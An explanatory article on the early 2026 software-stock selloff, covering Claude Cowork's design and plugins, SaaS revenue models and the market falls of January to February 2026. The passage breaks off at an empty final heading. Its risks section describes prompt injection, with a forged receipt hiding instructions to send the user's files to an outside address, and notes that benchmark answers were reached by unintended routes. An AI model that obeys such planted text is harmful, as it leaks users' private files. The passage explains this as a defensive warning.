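# The early 2026 software-stock selloff and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork

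## Software subscriptions and AI agents before January 2026

The early 2026 software-stock selloff was a steep fall in the share prices of companies that sell subscriptions to business software and data. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. On 30 January it added plugins for legal, sales, finance and other jobs. Many investors sold their shares because they feared that such agents would shrink the market for subscription software. In early February Information Age (2026) reported that the software and services companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, had lost about 1 trillion US dollars in value since 28 January. The index of those companies was then about 25% below its October 2025 peak. On 9 March Microsoft, the largest of them, announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for its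 own office programs that runs on a Claude model. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's shares had by then fallen more than 14% since Claude Cowork's release.

### How a subscription software company earns money

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that the vendor runs and customers use over the internet. Customers rent access, most often by the seat, which is the right of one named employee to use the program. A contract commonly lasts a year or more, and the customer pays whether or not the employee uses the program. Investopedia's *AI Could Spell Trouble for Software* (2026) gives the example of Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, which has had reliable revenue because it sells clients a set number of licences to its design programs for a set time. Income that continues until a customer cancels is called recurring revenue.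 It also tends to grow with the customer, because a company with more employees needs more seats, as heise online's *AI eats Software* (2026) explains.

As an illustration, a customer that rents 1,000 seats at 50 dollars a month each pays 600,000 dollars a year. Servers and customer support for this contract cost the vendor 120,000 dollars, leaving a gross profit of 480,000 dollars and a gross margin of 80%. The program already exists, so one more seat costs the vendor very little. If the customer hires 100 people who need the program and the vendor raises its price by 5%, to 630 dollars per seat a year, the next contract is worth 1,100 × 630 = 693,000 dollars, or 15.5% more revenue from the same customer.

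With ten such customers, the vendor would earn $6 million a year. If one leaves when its contract ends, the other nine account for $5.4 million of that, so gross retention, the share of last year's revenue that survives cancellations and reductions, is 90%. If all nine expand as just described, they pay $6.24 million. Net revenue retention, which also counts expansion, is then 104%, and the vendor's revenue grows by 4% without any new customers.

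The 90% is close to what real companies achieve. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026), by the consultancy Bain & Company, found that average gross retention was still around 90% or better during the selloff. Expansion had become the weaker part of the model. According to Bain, net revenue retention had stalled because most potential users of the core products already had them, so growth in seats contributed less than before. Some buyers were also buying AI tools with money they would earlier have spent on more software.

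### Why investors paid high multiples

A valuation multiple is a company's market value divided by a yearly financial figure, usually revenue or profit. A company worth $6 billion with $600 million in annual revenue trades at ten times revenue. Analysts also use forward earnings, the profit they expect over the next twelve months. Revenue is often more practical for valuing young software companies, because heavy spending on sales and product development can leave them with little or no profit even when their contracts are lucrative.

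Much of the height of these multiples follows from retention. If a group of customers yields a gross profit *G* this year, if the revenue from them changes each year by a factor *r*, and if an investor discounts future money at a yearly rate *d*, then the present value of all their gross profits is

*G* ÷ (1 − *r* ÷ (1 + *d*)).

The ten customers above yield 4.8 million dollars of gross profit. With a discount rate of 10% and no expansion (*r* = 0.90), their contracts are worth 26.4 million dollars, or 4.4 times one year's revenue. With net revenue retention of 104% (*r* = 1.04), they are worth 88 million dollars, or nearly 15 times revenue. Neither result is a realistic price for a company, because the formula leaves out the cost of sales staff, engineers and administration, and no customer base expands by 4% a year forever. But the gap between the two multiples comes entirely from an assumption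 about how customers will behave in later years, and investors who bought software shares at high multiples were relying on a similar assumption.

Investors had reasons to be confident in software, which Bain described as having been "sticky, less cyclical, and cash generative". *Tech’s riding the AI boom, but these stocks have fallen* (Burns, 2026) attributed the high valuations to recurring revenue, high margins and customers who stayed. A company that has kept years of records in one program and trained its staff on it takes a risk when it moves to another. Ingrid Curtis, the chief executive of the engineering firm Sparq, argued in WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) that valuations depended on these switching costs and the yearly price increases they allowed.

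The resulting valuations were high by most standards. Morgan Stanley's basket of SaaS shares had traded at an average of more than 55 times forward earnings over the past decade, according to Bloomberg data in The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026). In *StarMine Spotlight (#006)*, Dhillon (2026) calculated that the average for the larger and more profitable software and services companies in the S&P 500 was 32.6 times at their peak in late October 2025.

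### AI agents and the example of coding

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task of many steps by using files and other programs, whereas a chatbot replies to a question in text and leaves any further work to the user. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) divides such a system into a language model, a set of tools (such as databases and file systems), a memory, and a planning mechanism that breaks a request into actions. These parts run in a loop in which the model chooses an action based on the work so far, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action.

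Chasing unpaid invoices illustrates the difference. A chatbot can explain how to find the overdue ones, or draft a reminder for the user to copy into an email. An agent with the necessary access can open the accounts, find the overdue invoices, write a reminder to each customer and save the reminders for approval. Conventional accounting software can do this too, but only if an engineer has written the rules beforehand. Cao stresses that in an agent, the model works out the decision logic during the task. One general agent can therefore, in principle, handle work that would otherwise require several specialised programs, which is how the threat to software vendors arises.

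Programmers were early users of such agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a software project's files, writes and runs code, and uses the error messages to correct it. Programming suits this way of working because a test can quickly show whether the code runs. Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) called the product "an enormous hit with some software developers and hobbyists". Anthropic had expected developers to write code with it, but they quickly began using it for almost everything else as well, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch post for the office agent. The programmer Simon Willison had for some time called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) explained that it can do almost anything a computer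 can do by running code and typing commands, but only for people who know what they are doing.

Investors had expected software vendors' AI agents to lift the companies' shares in 2025, but the rollout was much slower than they had hoped, Investopedia reported. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records and sales, promoted its Agentforce product heavily without a significant effect on revenue, and Adobe did not update some of its AI-related measures in its December results, The Decoder noted. At the end of the year, investors could see enthusiastic users at Anthropic but little new revenue from the vendors' agents. In January 2026, after Cowork's release, Jordan Klein, a technology specialist at Mizuho Securities, wrote that it was just the type of capability investors had been fearing. His note is only indirect evidence of what investors thought in 2025, but he describes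 the fear as predating the product.

### Indexes and funds

Analysts and journalists measured the selloff with several indexes, whose members and weights differ enough to produce quite different figures for the same period.

News reports most often quote the S&P 500 Software & Services index. It covers the S&P 500 companies in one of the 25 industry groups of the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS). GICS generally classifies a company by the activity that brings in most of its revenue, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices* (2026). In February 2026 the index had 30 members, 22 of them makers of application or systems software. Microsoft made up roughly 55% of its market value, by Dhillon's figures. If Microsoft's shares do not move, the other 29 companies must fall by an average of about 2.2%, weighted by size, to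 bring the index down by 1%. The narrower S&P 500 Software index leaves out the services companies.

The fund that investors most often use to trade the software sector is the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV). An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of shares and itself trades like a share. According to its manager, iShares, IGV follows an index of North American software companies and some interactive media and services firms. Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* lists Microsoft at only 9.2% of the fund on 4 March 2026, just ahead of the data-analysis company Palantir, Oracle and Salesforce. It also lists two video game publishers and Strategy, a company best known for holding bitcoin, so IGV is a rather loose measure of subscription software for businesses.

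Smaller companies have more weight in the S&P Software & Services Select Industry Index and in XSW, the fund that tracks it. XSW weights its 137 holdings equally, according to the newsletter The Spill. Morgan Stanley's basket is the narrowest of these measures and the closest to the SaaS business model.

### The decline before Claude Cowork

Software shares had a mediocre year in 2025, and SaaS shares had a bad one. In the table below, the wider-market figures come from Silverblatt's *U.S. Equities December 2025* (2025), the S&P 500 Software figures from the data service YCharts, the IGV figures from Total Real Returns, and the SaaS basket figures from The Decoder.

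| Index, fund or basket | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 Information Technology | +23.3% |
| S&P 500 | +16.4% |
| S&P 500 Software | +11.6% |
| IGV (dividends included) | +5.6% |
| Morgan Stanley SaaS basket | −11% |

Two large companies, Microsoft and Palantir, account for much of the spread. Microsoft returned 15.6% in 2025, according to Morningstar's *These stocks drove the US market's gains in 2025*, and Palantir's shares more than doubled. Both lifted the broad indexes while many vendors of office and business applications lost value.

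Salesforce shares fell about 24% and Adobe shares about 20% between early February and the end of December 2025, calculated from figures WTOP reported in early February 2026. At that point, Salesforce was down about 45% over twelve months and 28% since New Year, and Adobe was down more than 38% and 23%. When analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer downgraded Adobe in January 2026, they cited the effect of generative AI on prices and subscriber growth, along with new creative tools from OpenAI and Meta, according to Investopedia. Office agents were not the main concern about Adobe.

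The software sector as a whole turned down in the autumn. IGV peaked on 22 September 2025 and ended the year about 10% below that high, according to return figures from Total Real Returns. Figures in Equibles' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF* imply a year-end price of just under $106. S&P 500 Software lost 6.2% in the three months to 29 December, according to YCharts, while the S&P 500 rose slightly in the last quarter. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, also became more active. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) found that the portion of North American software shares out on loan had been rising since September.

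Lenders had grown more cautious even earlier. Credit Benchmark, which pools internal credit-risk assessments from more than 40 financial institutions, found that the credit quality of software companies began to worsen meaningfully in 2023. Between December 2021 and December 2025, it deteriorated by 13.9% worldwide and 4.2% in North America. David Carruthers, a research adviser at the company, told WTOP that the start of this decline coincided almost exactly with the first widespread fears of AI disruption. Interest rates were also high at the time, and high rates strain indebted companies in any industry, so the timing alone does not establish that AI was the cause.

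Valuations had also fallen far by the start of January. About a week after Cowork's release, Morgan Stanley's basket traded at 18 times forward earnings, its lowest multiple on record, having fallen 15% since New Year. If profit forecasts barely changed in those weeks, the multiple at the start of January was about 21, already far below the ten-year average of more than 55. Falling prices may not explain the whole difference, because multiples also shrink when companies that used to earn very little become solidly profitable.

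The decline continued into the new year. Salesforce and Adobe fell by about 5% on 2 January, the first trading day of 2026 and ten days before Anthropic released Cowork, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Salesforce and Adobe Start 2026 With a 5% Plunge* (2026).

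## How Claude Cowork and its plugins work

Anthropic built Claude Cowork to give office workers what programmers already had in Claude Code. It released the agent on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version meant to show how people would use it. At first it was available only in the Claude desktop app for Mac, to subscribers on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic added the Pro plan, which cost $20 a month by Willison's account, on 16 January, and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations on 23 January. It extended the preview to Windows on 10 February. In the first days after the release, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that the tool could threaten dozens of startups.

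Cowork and Claude Code share the same foundations. Both are agentic harnesses, software that lets an AI model use tools and limits what it may do. Claude Code's users typed commands into a terminal, a text-only window that many office workers never open. Cowork offered similar abilities through an ordinary message box and added instructions for producing documents and presentations.

The first version ran on the user's own computer, in what Anthropic's *Release notes* describe as an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. According to Anthropic's more exact technical description of local sessions, the loop in which Claude chooses its next action, reads files and writes them runs directly on the device. Only the commands and code that Claude writes run inside the virtual machine, which keeps a faulty script away from the rest of the system. Claude models run in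 data centres, so the text of any file that Claude read still left the computer.

### How a task runs

One of Anthropic's launch examples was an expense list made from screenshots. Suppose an employee has 60 receipts in a folder. She connects the folder to Cowork and asks for a spreadsheet of her travel costs by month, with anything over $200 marked for her manager. Claude can read and change files in that folder but cannot open others unless she grants access. She can also save standing instructions, such as using euros in all her reports.

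Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes the next steps. Claude analyses the request and makes a plan, which she can follow and correct during the work. If some receipts are in her email, Claude can fetch them through a connector, which lets an agent read from or act in another program. If the job is large, Claude splits it among sub-agents, which are further copies of Claude that work at the same time. Here, three of them might read 20 receipts each. Claude then writes and runs a short program that sorts the amounts and builds an Excel file with working formulas.

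At launch, Anthropic said that Claude would ask before taking any significant action. The current version has three approval settings. In manual mode, Claude pauses for approval. In automatic mode, it checks each action itself and blocks those it judges unsafe. The third setting skips both approvals and automatic checks. Users can also block individual connector tools, and these blocks apply in every mode. Claude must always ask before permanently deleting a file.

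A Cowork task can take dozens of steps, and each step uses tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure usage. A task therefore uses more tokens than a chat reply. When Pro subscribers gained access, Anthropic warned them that they might reach their usage limits faster, The Decoder reported.

### What a plugin contains

Cowork has no built-in information about how a particular company closes its books or answers a complaint. The plugins introduced on 30 January addressed this. A plugin is a package that adapts the agent to one kind of job, and Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists four possible components.

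Skills are written instructions for a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and Claude consults them whenever they seem relevant. Commands are shortcuts that the user types after a slash to start a set procedure. Connectors supply data from other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. In an example from SiliconANGLE (2026), a salesperson's plugin could use a connector to pull leads from a customer database. Sub-agents are versions of Claude with their own instructions and data permissions, such as one that draws every chart in the company's style.

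Claude World, an unofficial guide, describes a plugin as a folder that holds a short file with the plugin's name and version, a file listing its connections, and subfolders for commands and skills. All of it is plain text, with no program to compile or server to set up, so a department head who can write clear instructions can change how the plugin works. The January plugins therefore contained no new AI model, only instructions for an existing model on how to do particular jobs and where to find the data.

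Anthropic published 11 plugins that its own staff had built and used:

| Plugin | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Tasks, calendars and daily routines |
| Enterprise search | Finding information across a company's programs and documents |
| Sales | Research on prospects, preparation of deals |
| Finance | Financial analysis, models and key figures |
| Data | Database queries, charts and interpretation |
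| Legal | Document review, risks and compliance |
| Marketing | Content, campaigns and product launches |
| Customer support | Sorting of problems, draft replies |
| Product management | Specifications, priorities and progress |
| Biology research | Literature searches, analysis and experiment plans |
| Plugin Create/Customize | Building and adapting plugins |

The plugins worked on every paid plan and were open source, so anyone could read, copy and alter them. Many of their connectors linked to existing subscription products or specialist databases. The biology plugin, for example, connects to the literature index PubMed and to Benchling, a program for laboratory records, according to *Knowledge Work Plugins*, the description of the public collection. At first Cowork saved plugins only on the individual user's machine, which made them awkward for a large company to distribute. A plugin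 marketplace and controls for administrators followed on 24 February.

### The legal plugin

Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the published guide to the legal plugin, lists five commands and six skills for in-house lawyers. The plugin centres on the playbook, a text file in which the legal team records which contract terms it wants, which it can accept, and which a senior colleague or an outside firm must see.

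The sample playbook's standard position is to cap each side's liability at 12 months of fees, and anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable. The team can therefore agree to a supplier's draft with an 18-month limit, but must escalate one with no limit. To run the check, a lawyer types the command for contract review, uploads the draft, and adds context such as which side the company is on and when the deal must close. Claude then flags each clause green, yellow or red, and suggests replacement wording for the yellow and red ones.

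Claude makes these comparisons by reading both texts, without fixed rules, so it may still match an unusually worded clause to the playbook, but it may also misjudge the clause.

A command runs a quicker check on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which companies sign before they share confidential information. The sample criteria include obligations on both sides, a term of two to three years, and the usual exceptions for information that is already public or independently developed. The command marks an NDA green if it can go for signature, yellow if a lawyer should look at specific points, and red if it needs a full review.

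Compliance has a skill but no command of its own. The skill covers European and Californian privacy law, contracts for processing personal data, and requests from people who want to see or delete the data a company holds on them. Another command uses the team's templates to draft replies to these requests. Of the remaining two commands, one looks up existing agreements with a supplier and the other prepares briefings.

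The plugin had no legal database. Its ready-made connections were to Slack, Box, Egnyte, Atlassian and Microsoft 365, which hold a company's messages, files and projects rather than the maintained collections of statutes and court decisions that legal publishers sell. Claude could write a research brief on a legal question, but the plugin gave it no authoritative source to check the brief against. Unfiltered Bits' *Claude Enters the Legal Market* likewise said that specialised tools still added value "for now" in research that needs current and reliable sources. The plugin also had no sub-agents, and its sample positions reflected US law, so a German or Dutch company would have had to rewrite them.

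Anthropic's guide states that the plugin does not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before anyone relies on it for a legal decision. *Legal*, the plugin's product page, repeats the point for all outputs. If a lawyer has to reread the whole contract to check the flags, the plugin saves only the time spent drafting changes. A company saves much more if it lets green NDAs go through without a second reading, as in the guide's example, but then it relies on Claude's sorting.

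Anthropic later filled much of the gap in research. On 12 May it released another 12 legal plugins and more than 20 connectors. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) reported that legal professionals had become Cowork's most engaged users among knowledge workers. The new connectors reach Westlaw, a large legal research database owned by Thomson Reuters, through that company's CoCounsel product, according to a summary of *anthropics/claude-for-legal* by francocdev. Users therefore still get access to the proprietary material through the company that sells it.

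### Claude Opus 4.6

The model that makes an agent's decisions limits how well the agent can perform. On 5 February, six days after the plugins, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work within Cowork. Anthropic promoted it for financial analysis, research, documents, spreadsheets and presentations, as well as programming. The table gives Anthropic's published scores for tasks close to office work. The GDPval-AA rating is taken from ITPro's report.

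| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks in finance, law and other fields | 1,606 points | 144 above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 190 above Opus 4.5 |
| Finance Agent | Research in US company filings | 60.7% | 5.47% better than Opus 4.5 |
| TaxEval | Tax questions | 76.0% | Highest score at the time |
| BrowseComp | Hard-to-find information online | 83.97% | Highest score at the time |
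| MRCR v2 | Eight passages hidden in about a million tokens of text | 76% | Sonnet 4.5: 18.5% |

GDPval-AA rates models in Elo points, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A model with a 144-point lead wins about 70% of direct comparisons, and one with a 190-point lead wins about 75%. Opus 4.6 was therefore clearly better than its rivals at such work, but the rating does not show how often a manager could use the result unchanged. Finance Agent is a better guide to that, and the best model available still failed about four in ten of its tasks. Anthropic later lowered the BrowseComp figure slightly, to 83.73%, after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes.

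Anthropic also ran a private test of about 50 tasks from investment banking, private equity and corporate finance. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 scored more than 23 percentage points above Sonnet 4.5, a model from a few months earlier. This result is weaker evidence than the outside benchmarks because Anthropic designed the test and chose the model for comparison.

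Along with the model, Anthropic updated Claude in Excel, its add-in for Microsoft's spreadsheet program, so that it could edit pivot tables and charts and plan longer jobs before starting. A new add-in for PowerPoint could build slides in a client's own template. In the same announcement, Anthropic pointed finance teams to the January plugin, which covers journal entries, account reconciliation and the analysis of differences between budgeted and actual figures. The company told users to keep reviewing the results and called human judgment essential for high-stakes work.

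After Opus 4.6, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The February scores therefore show what investors could see at the time but are a poor guide to what Cowork can do now.

### Risks and limits

Anthropic's launch post warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to and might misread an instruction, so it advised users to be very clear about such actions. For example, "Clean up this folder" could mean sorting the files or deleting some of them. A misunderstanding is riskier with an agent than with a chatbot because the agent may act on it before the user notices.

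The launch post also warned of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read. In the expense report example, a forged receipt could contain a line in tiny print telling Claude to send the other files in the folder to an outside address. A language model takes in both the user's request and the receipt as text, and it can mistake words in the receipt for a request from the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that an attack requires Claude to read something from outside the sources the user trusts and to be able to do something harmful. Removing either condition makes the attack much harder, but a useful office agent usually needs both, because it reads incoming email and suppliers' contracts and takes actions for the user.

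An earlier version of Anthropic's safety page listed two protections. The company had trained Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, and separate programs scanned untrusted content before Claude used it. The page also said the chances of an attack were "still non-zero". The current version lists six protections but keeps that phrase. In January, Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported that a known weakness in Claude Code also affected Cowork.

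Anthropic advises users to keep financial documents and passwords out of connected folders, make backups, and watch for signs that Claude is opening files they did not mention. It concedes that users cannot be expected to check every command, but it holds them responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf, including sending messages and making purchases.

The local version also made session records hard for organisations to control. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, an assessment for the university's staff, found that these records stayed on each person's laptop, where the university could neither delete them nor ensure they survived. If an employee connected a folder of student records by mistake, no audit trail would show what Claude had processed.

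### From the user's computer to Anthropic's servers

Anthropic ended Cowork's research preview on 9 April, making it generally available on Mac and Windows and letting Enterprise administrators decide which teams could use it. By then Cowork could run tasks on a schedule and, for Pro and Max subscribers, operate other programs by clicking and typing on the screen. Screen control, which was still a preview in March, lets the agent work in programs that have no connector. It also removes a protection, because no virtual machine separates Claude from whatever is on the screen.

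On 7 July Anthropic began bringing Cowork to the web and phones, which required moving the work from the user's device to its own servers. A task could now continue after the user closed the laptop. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* noted that local sessions remained available. More than 90% of Cowork use was unrelated to software development, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. In a sample of sessions, roughly half the use was what Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) calls "the work around the work", tasks that occur in many jobs but are rarely anyone's main responsibility.

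Since 16 September Anthropic has been merging Cowork with ordinary chat, so users no longer choose between them and can hand over a task in any conversation. Outside companies now also supply plugins. One from Salesforce, in beta since 15 September, contains 37 sales skills and works on the seller's Salesforce records.

Since 6 October, all new Cowork tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and the newer Ultra) have run in the cloud, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* confirms that subscribers cannot switch back. Their folders stay on their computers. When a task needs a file, Claude fetches a copy through the desktop app, which must be open. People who want the whole task to run on their own machine have to use Claude Code. For Team and Enterprise customers, the cloud version is still in beta, and Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes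 a setting that keeps new tasks local for users who do not yet have the merged version.

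## How the selloff unfolded, January to March 2026

The first large falls came on Tuesday 13 January, the day after Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Salesforce closed down 6.5%, its biggest one-day loss since May 2024 and the worst result in the S&P 500 that day. Adobe lost 5.4% and closed at its lowest price in more than three years. *Salesforce and Adobe see their stocks slide as AI fears intensify* (Ji, 2026) attributed the falls to worries about AI in general and did not mention Cowork. Oppenheimer had downgraded Adobe that day, and one fund manager told Ji that investors were selling software shares to buy chipmakers.

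By the end of the week, reporters were linking the selloff to Cowork. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had lost 16% in its worst week since 2022, and Adobe and Salesforce had each lost more than 11%, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) attributed the falls to the agent's release and viral success. Malik (2026), in *From Intuit To Adobe To Salesforce, SaaS Stocks Stumble*, was more cautious, writing that investors had been moving from niche software into AI hardware since New Year and that Cowork intensified the selling.

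Software stocks fell again in late January as companies reported results. Microsoft closed down 10% on Thursday 29 January, losing $357 billion in market value, after reporting slower cloud growth, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). ServiceNow, whose software runs IT and personnel departments, fell 10% despite beating profit forecasts. SAP, the German maker of business software, fell about 15% after its backlog of cloud contracts grew less than analysts had expected. CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear* reported that IGV fell 5.4% that day, its largest loss since April 2025. That left the fund about 22% below its recent high, beyond the 20% fall that traders call a bear market.

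In the same week, Google began rolling out Project Genie, a tool that turns text or image prompts into virtual worlds. Video game shares fell, and IGV holds some of them. The fund fell 15% in January, its worst month since 2008.

### The plunge of 3 and 4 February

Anthropic published its 11 plugins on Friday 30 January. IGV had been falling since the previous Tuesday, and it fell again that Friday and on Monday. The market reacted sharply only on Tuesday 3 February, starting in Europe. Easton, Ren and Reinicke's *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* reported that, before US markets opened, traders were pointing to Anthropic's website to explain steep falls in the credit-data company Experian, RELX and London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). RELX owns LexisNexis, the main competitor of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw in legal research, and LSEG has a large financial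 data business besides its exchange.

The selling spread from legal and data companies to most of the software sector, and then to the investment firms that lend to it. IGV closed down 4.6%, bringing its six-session loss to more than 14%, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6%, and an index of financial services firms fell almost 7%. The S&P 500 fell only about 0.8%.

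Many widely repeated figures for that Tuesday were taken during trading, not at the close. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) reported Thomson Reuters down more than 17% in Toronto shortly before noon New York time. A Reuters report from the same session, republished by LexisNexis as *Anthropic’s new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, put the fall at nearly 18%. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* then gave 18% as the result for the day, although the shares had recovered slightly and closed about 16% lower. An early Bloomberg report gave LSEG's lowest point as a fall of 7.9%, but the shares kept falling and closed down 12.8%.

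The table lists the two kinds of figure separately. The changes for RELX and LSEG are calculated from the closing prices in MoneyAM's *Late market roundup*, which also gives the figure for Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of legal and tax information. Most of the North American closes come from Invezz's *Why Anthropic’s new Claude plugins sparked global selloff in software stocks*. *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (Lee and Salve, 2026) gives the closes for the application vendors and the changes for the two Indian companies. The figures for lenders are lows from Easton and colleagues' report.

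| Type | Company or index | Date | At the close | During trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and data publishers | Thomson Reuters | 3 Feb | about −16% | nearly −18% |
| | RELX | 3 Feb | −14.4% | |
| | Wolters Kluwer | 3 Feb | about −13% | |
| | LSEG | 3 Feb | −12.8% | |
| | FactSet | 3 Feb | about −10.5% | |
| Legal services and software | LegalZoom | 3 Feb | nearly −20% | |
| | CS Disco | 3 Feb | about −12% | |
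| Application vendors | Intuit | 3 Feb | nearly −11% | |
| | ServiceNow | 3 Feb | nearly −7% | |
| | Salesforce | 3 Feb | about −7% | |
| Indian IT services | Nifty IT index | 4 Feb | about −6% | |
| | Infosys | 4 Feb | about −7% | |
| | Tata Consultancy Services | 4 Feb | about −7% | |
| Lenders and their managers | Blue Owl | 3 Feb | | up to −13% |
| | Ares, KKR, TPG | 3 Feb | | more than −10% |
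| | Apollo, Blackstone | 3 Feb | | up to −8% |

Companies that sell legal work or professional information fell further that day than the big application vendors, which had lost more before then. By Tuesday's close, Intuit was down more than 34% since New Year, ServiceNow 28% and Salesforce almost 26%.

Some analysts reacted to the news much more mildly than the market did. Morgan Stanley analysts led by Toni Kaplan called the legal plugin a sign of growing competition for Thomson Reuters and "thus a potential negative". Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments in Toronto, said investors sometimes sell before they have examined the news.

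On Wednesday 4 February the selling reached Asia. Indian IT companies, which supply programmers and support staff to foreign businesses, had been among the country's top gainers on Tuesday because of a trade deal with the United States. A day later their index had its worst day in nearly six years. In Tokyo the IT services provider TIS fell almost 16%, and in Hong Kong the software company Kingdee fell more than 12%. Xero, which sells online accounting software, fell as much as 16% during trading in Sydney.

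Advertising groups had also fallen on Tuesday. WPP lost 8.7% in London and Publicis 8.9% in Paris, although Publicis investors may have been reacting to the company's results, published the same day. Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, found that most of the hardest-hit legal, data and software companies won back part of their losses on Wednesday. All of them were still below their level at the start of the week.

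### Why lenders fell too

Investment firms had lent heavily to software companies because subscription income seemed a safe source of interest payments. If that income shrinks, a borrower has less money to pay its lender, and the lender can recover less by selling the company. Business development companies are funds that lend mostly to smaller and privately owned businesses. Barclays estimated that software made up about 20% of their investments, up from roughly 10% in 2016, according to Invezz. Many of these funds trade on a stock exchange, so their prices move every day, while the loans they hold rarely change hands.

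Banks also arrange loans and sell them on to investors. According to *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by iTiger, software accounts for around 13% of such loans to companies with weak credit ratings. Their prices had been falling since mid-January. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, found that in four weeks more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies had dropped to distressed levels, prices so low that buyers seriously doubted full repayment.

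On 5 February Blue Owl told investors that software made up 8% of the assets it manages, but its shares were still heading for an eleventh straight daily fall. Apollo had reduced its exposure before the selloff, cutting software's share of its direct lending funds by almost half during 2025, from about 20% at the start of the year.

### The name "SaaSpocalypse"

The selloff's nickname comes from the equity trading desk at Jefferies, a US investment bank. Jeffrey Favuzza, who works there, told Bloomberg, "We call it the ‘SaaSpocalypse,’ an apocalypse for software-as-a-service stocks." He described the trading as "‘get me out’ style selling", which gave Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* its title.

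Bloomberg published the article on 3 February, while Thomson Reuters shares were down nearly 11% in premarket trading. Favuzza's "we call it" also implies that the desk was already using the word, so it probably referred at first to the January slump and only later to the crash that followed the plugins. Reuters used "software-mageddon" instead.

### From 5 to 17 February

On Thursday 5 February, the S&P 500 Software & Services index fell 4.6%, its seventh loss in a row, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters. ServiceNow lost 7.6%, Microsoft 5% and Salesforce 4.7%. Thomson Reuters fell another 5.6% even though it raised its dividend and published results close to forecasts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, and financial services shares dropped on the news, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026).

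In Europe, where the plunge had begun, prices were already recovering. LSEG closed 5.8% higher that Thursday, RELX 2.9% and Wolters Kluwer 2%.

IGV fell 12% from Monday to Thursday. Together with a 15% fall in January, that left the fund about 25% below its level at New Year. Salesforce was trading at 14 times the profit analysts expected over the next twelve months, compared with an average of 46 over the past decade (Bloomberg, 2026).

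Buyers returned on Friday 6 February, but the S&P 500 Software & Services index still ended the week around 8% lower, according to Information Age. Thomson Reuters shares fell 20% in Toronto, their steepest weekly fall ever, and Morningstar, the financial research firm, had its worst week since 2009. HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler, which sell marketing, teamwork and security software respectively, each lost more than 16%.

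The selloff barely affected the wider market. Struta (2026) calculated that S&P's index of North American software companies was down more than 20% for the year by 6 February, while the S&P 500 was flat. On Monday 9 February the S&P 500 closed just below its record high. Investors were moving money from software into other industries, including energy, consumer staples and manufacturing.

On 10 February, Altruist, which serves financial advisers, triggered the next round of selling when it presented an AI tool for tax planning. Shares of brokers and wealth managers fell. Raymond James closed down 8.8%, LPL Financial 8.3% and Charles Schwab 7.4%, according to Dominion CS. LPL had been down 11% around midday. By mid-February, the selling had also spread to consulting and logistics companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

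The rebound in software shares did not last. By 17 February Intuit was down 40% for the year, compared with 34% two weeks earlier (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, was down 33%, and the French design-software company Dassault Systèmes was down 32%. Fund managers at Amundi and Lazard Frères Gestion said it was still too early to buy.

### How much value investors lost

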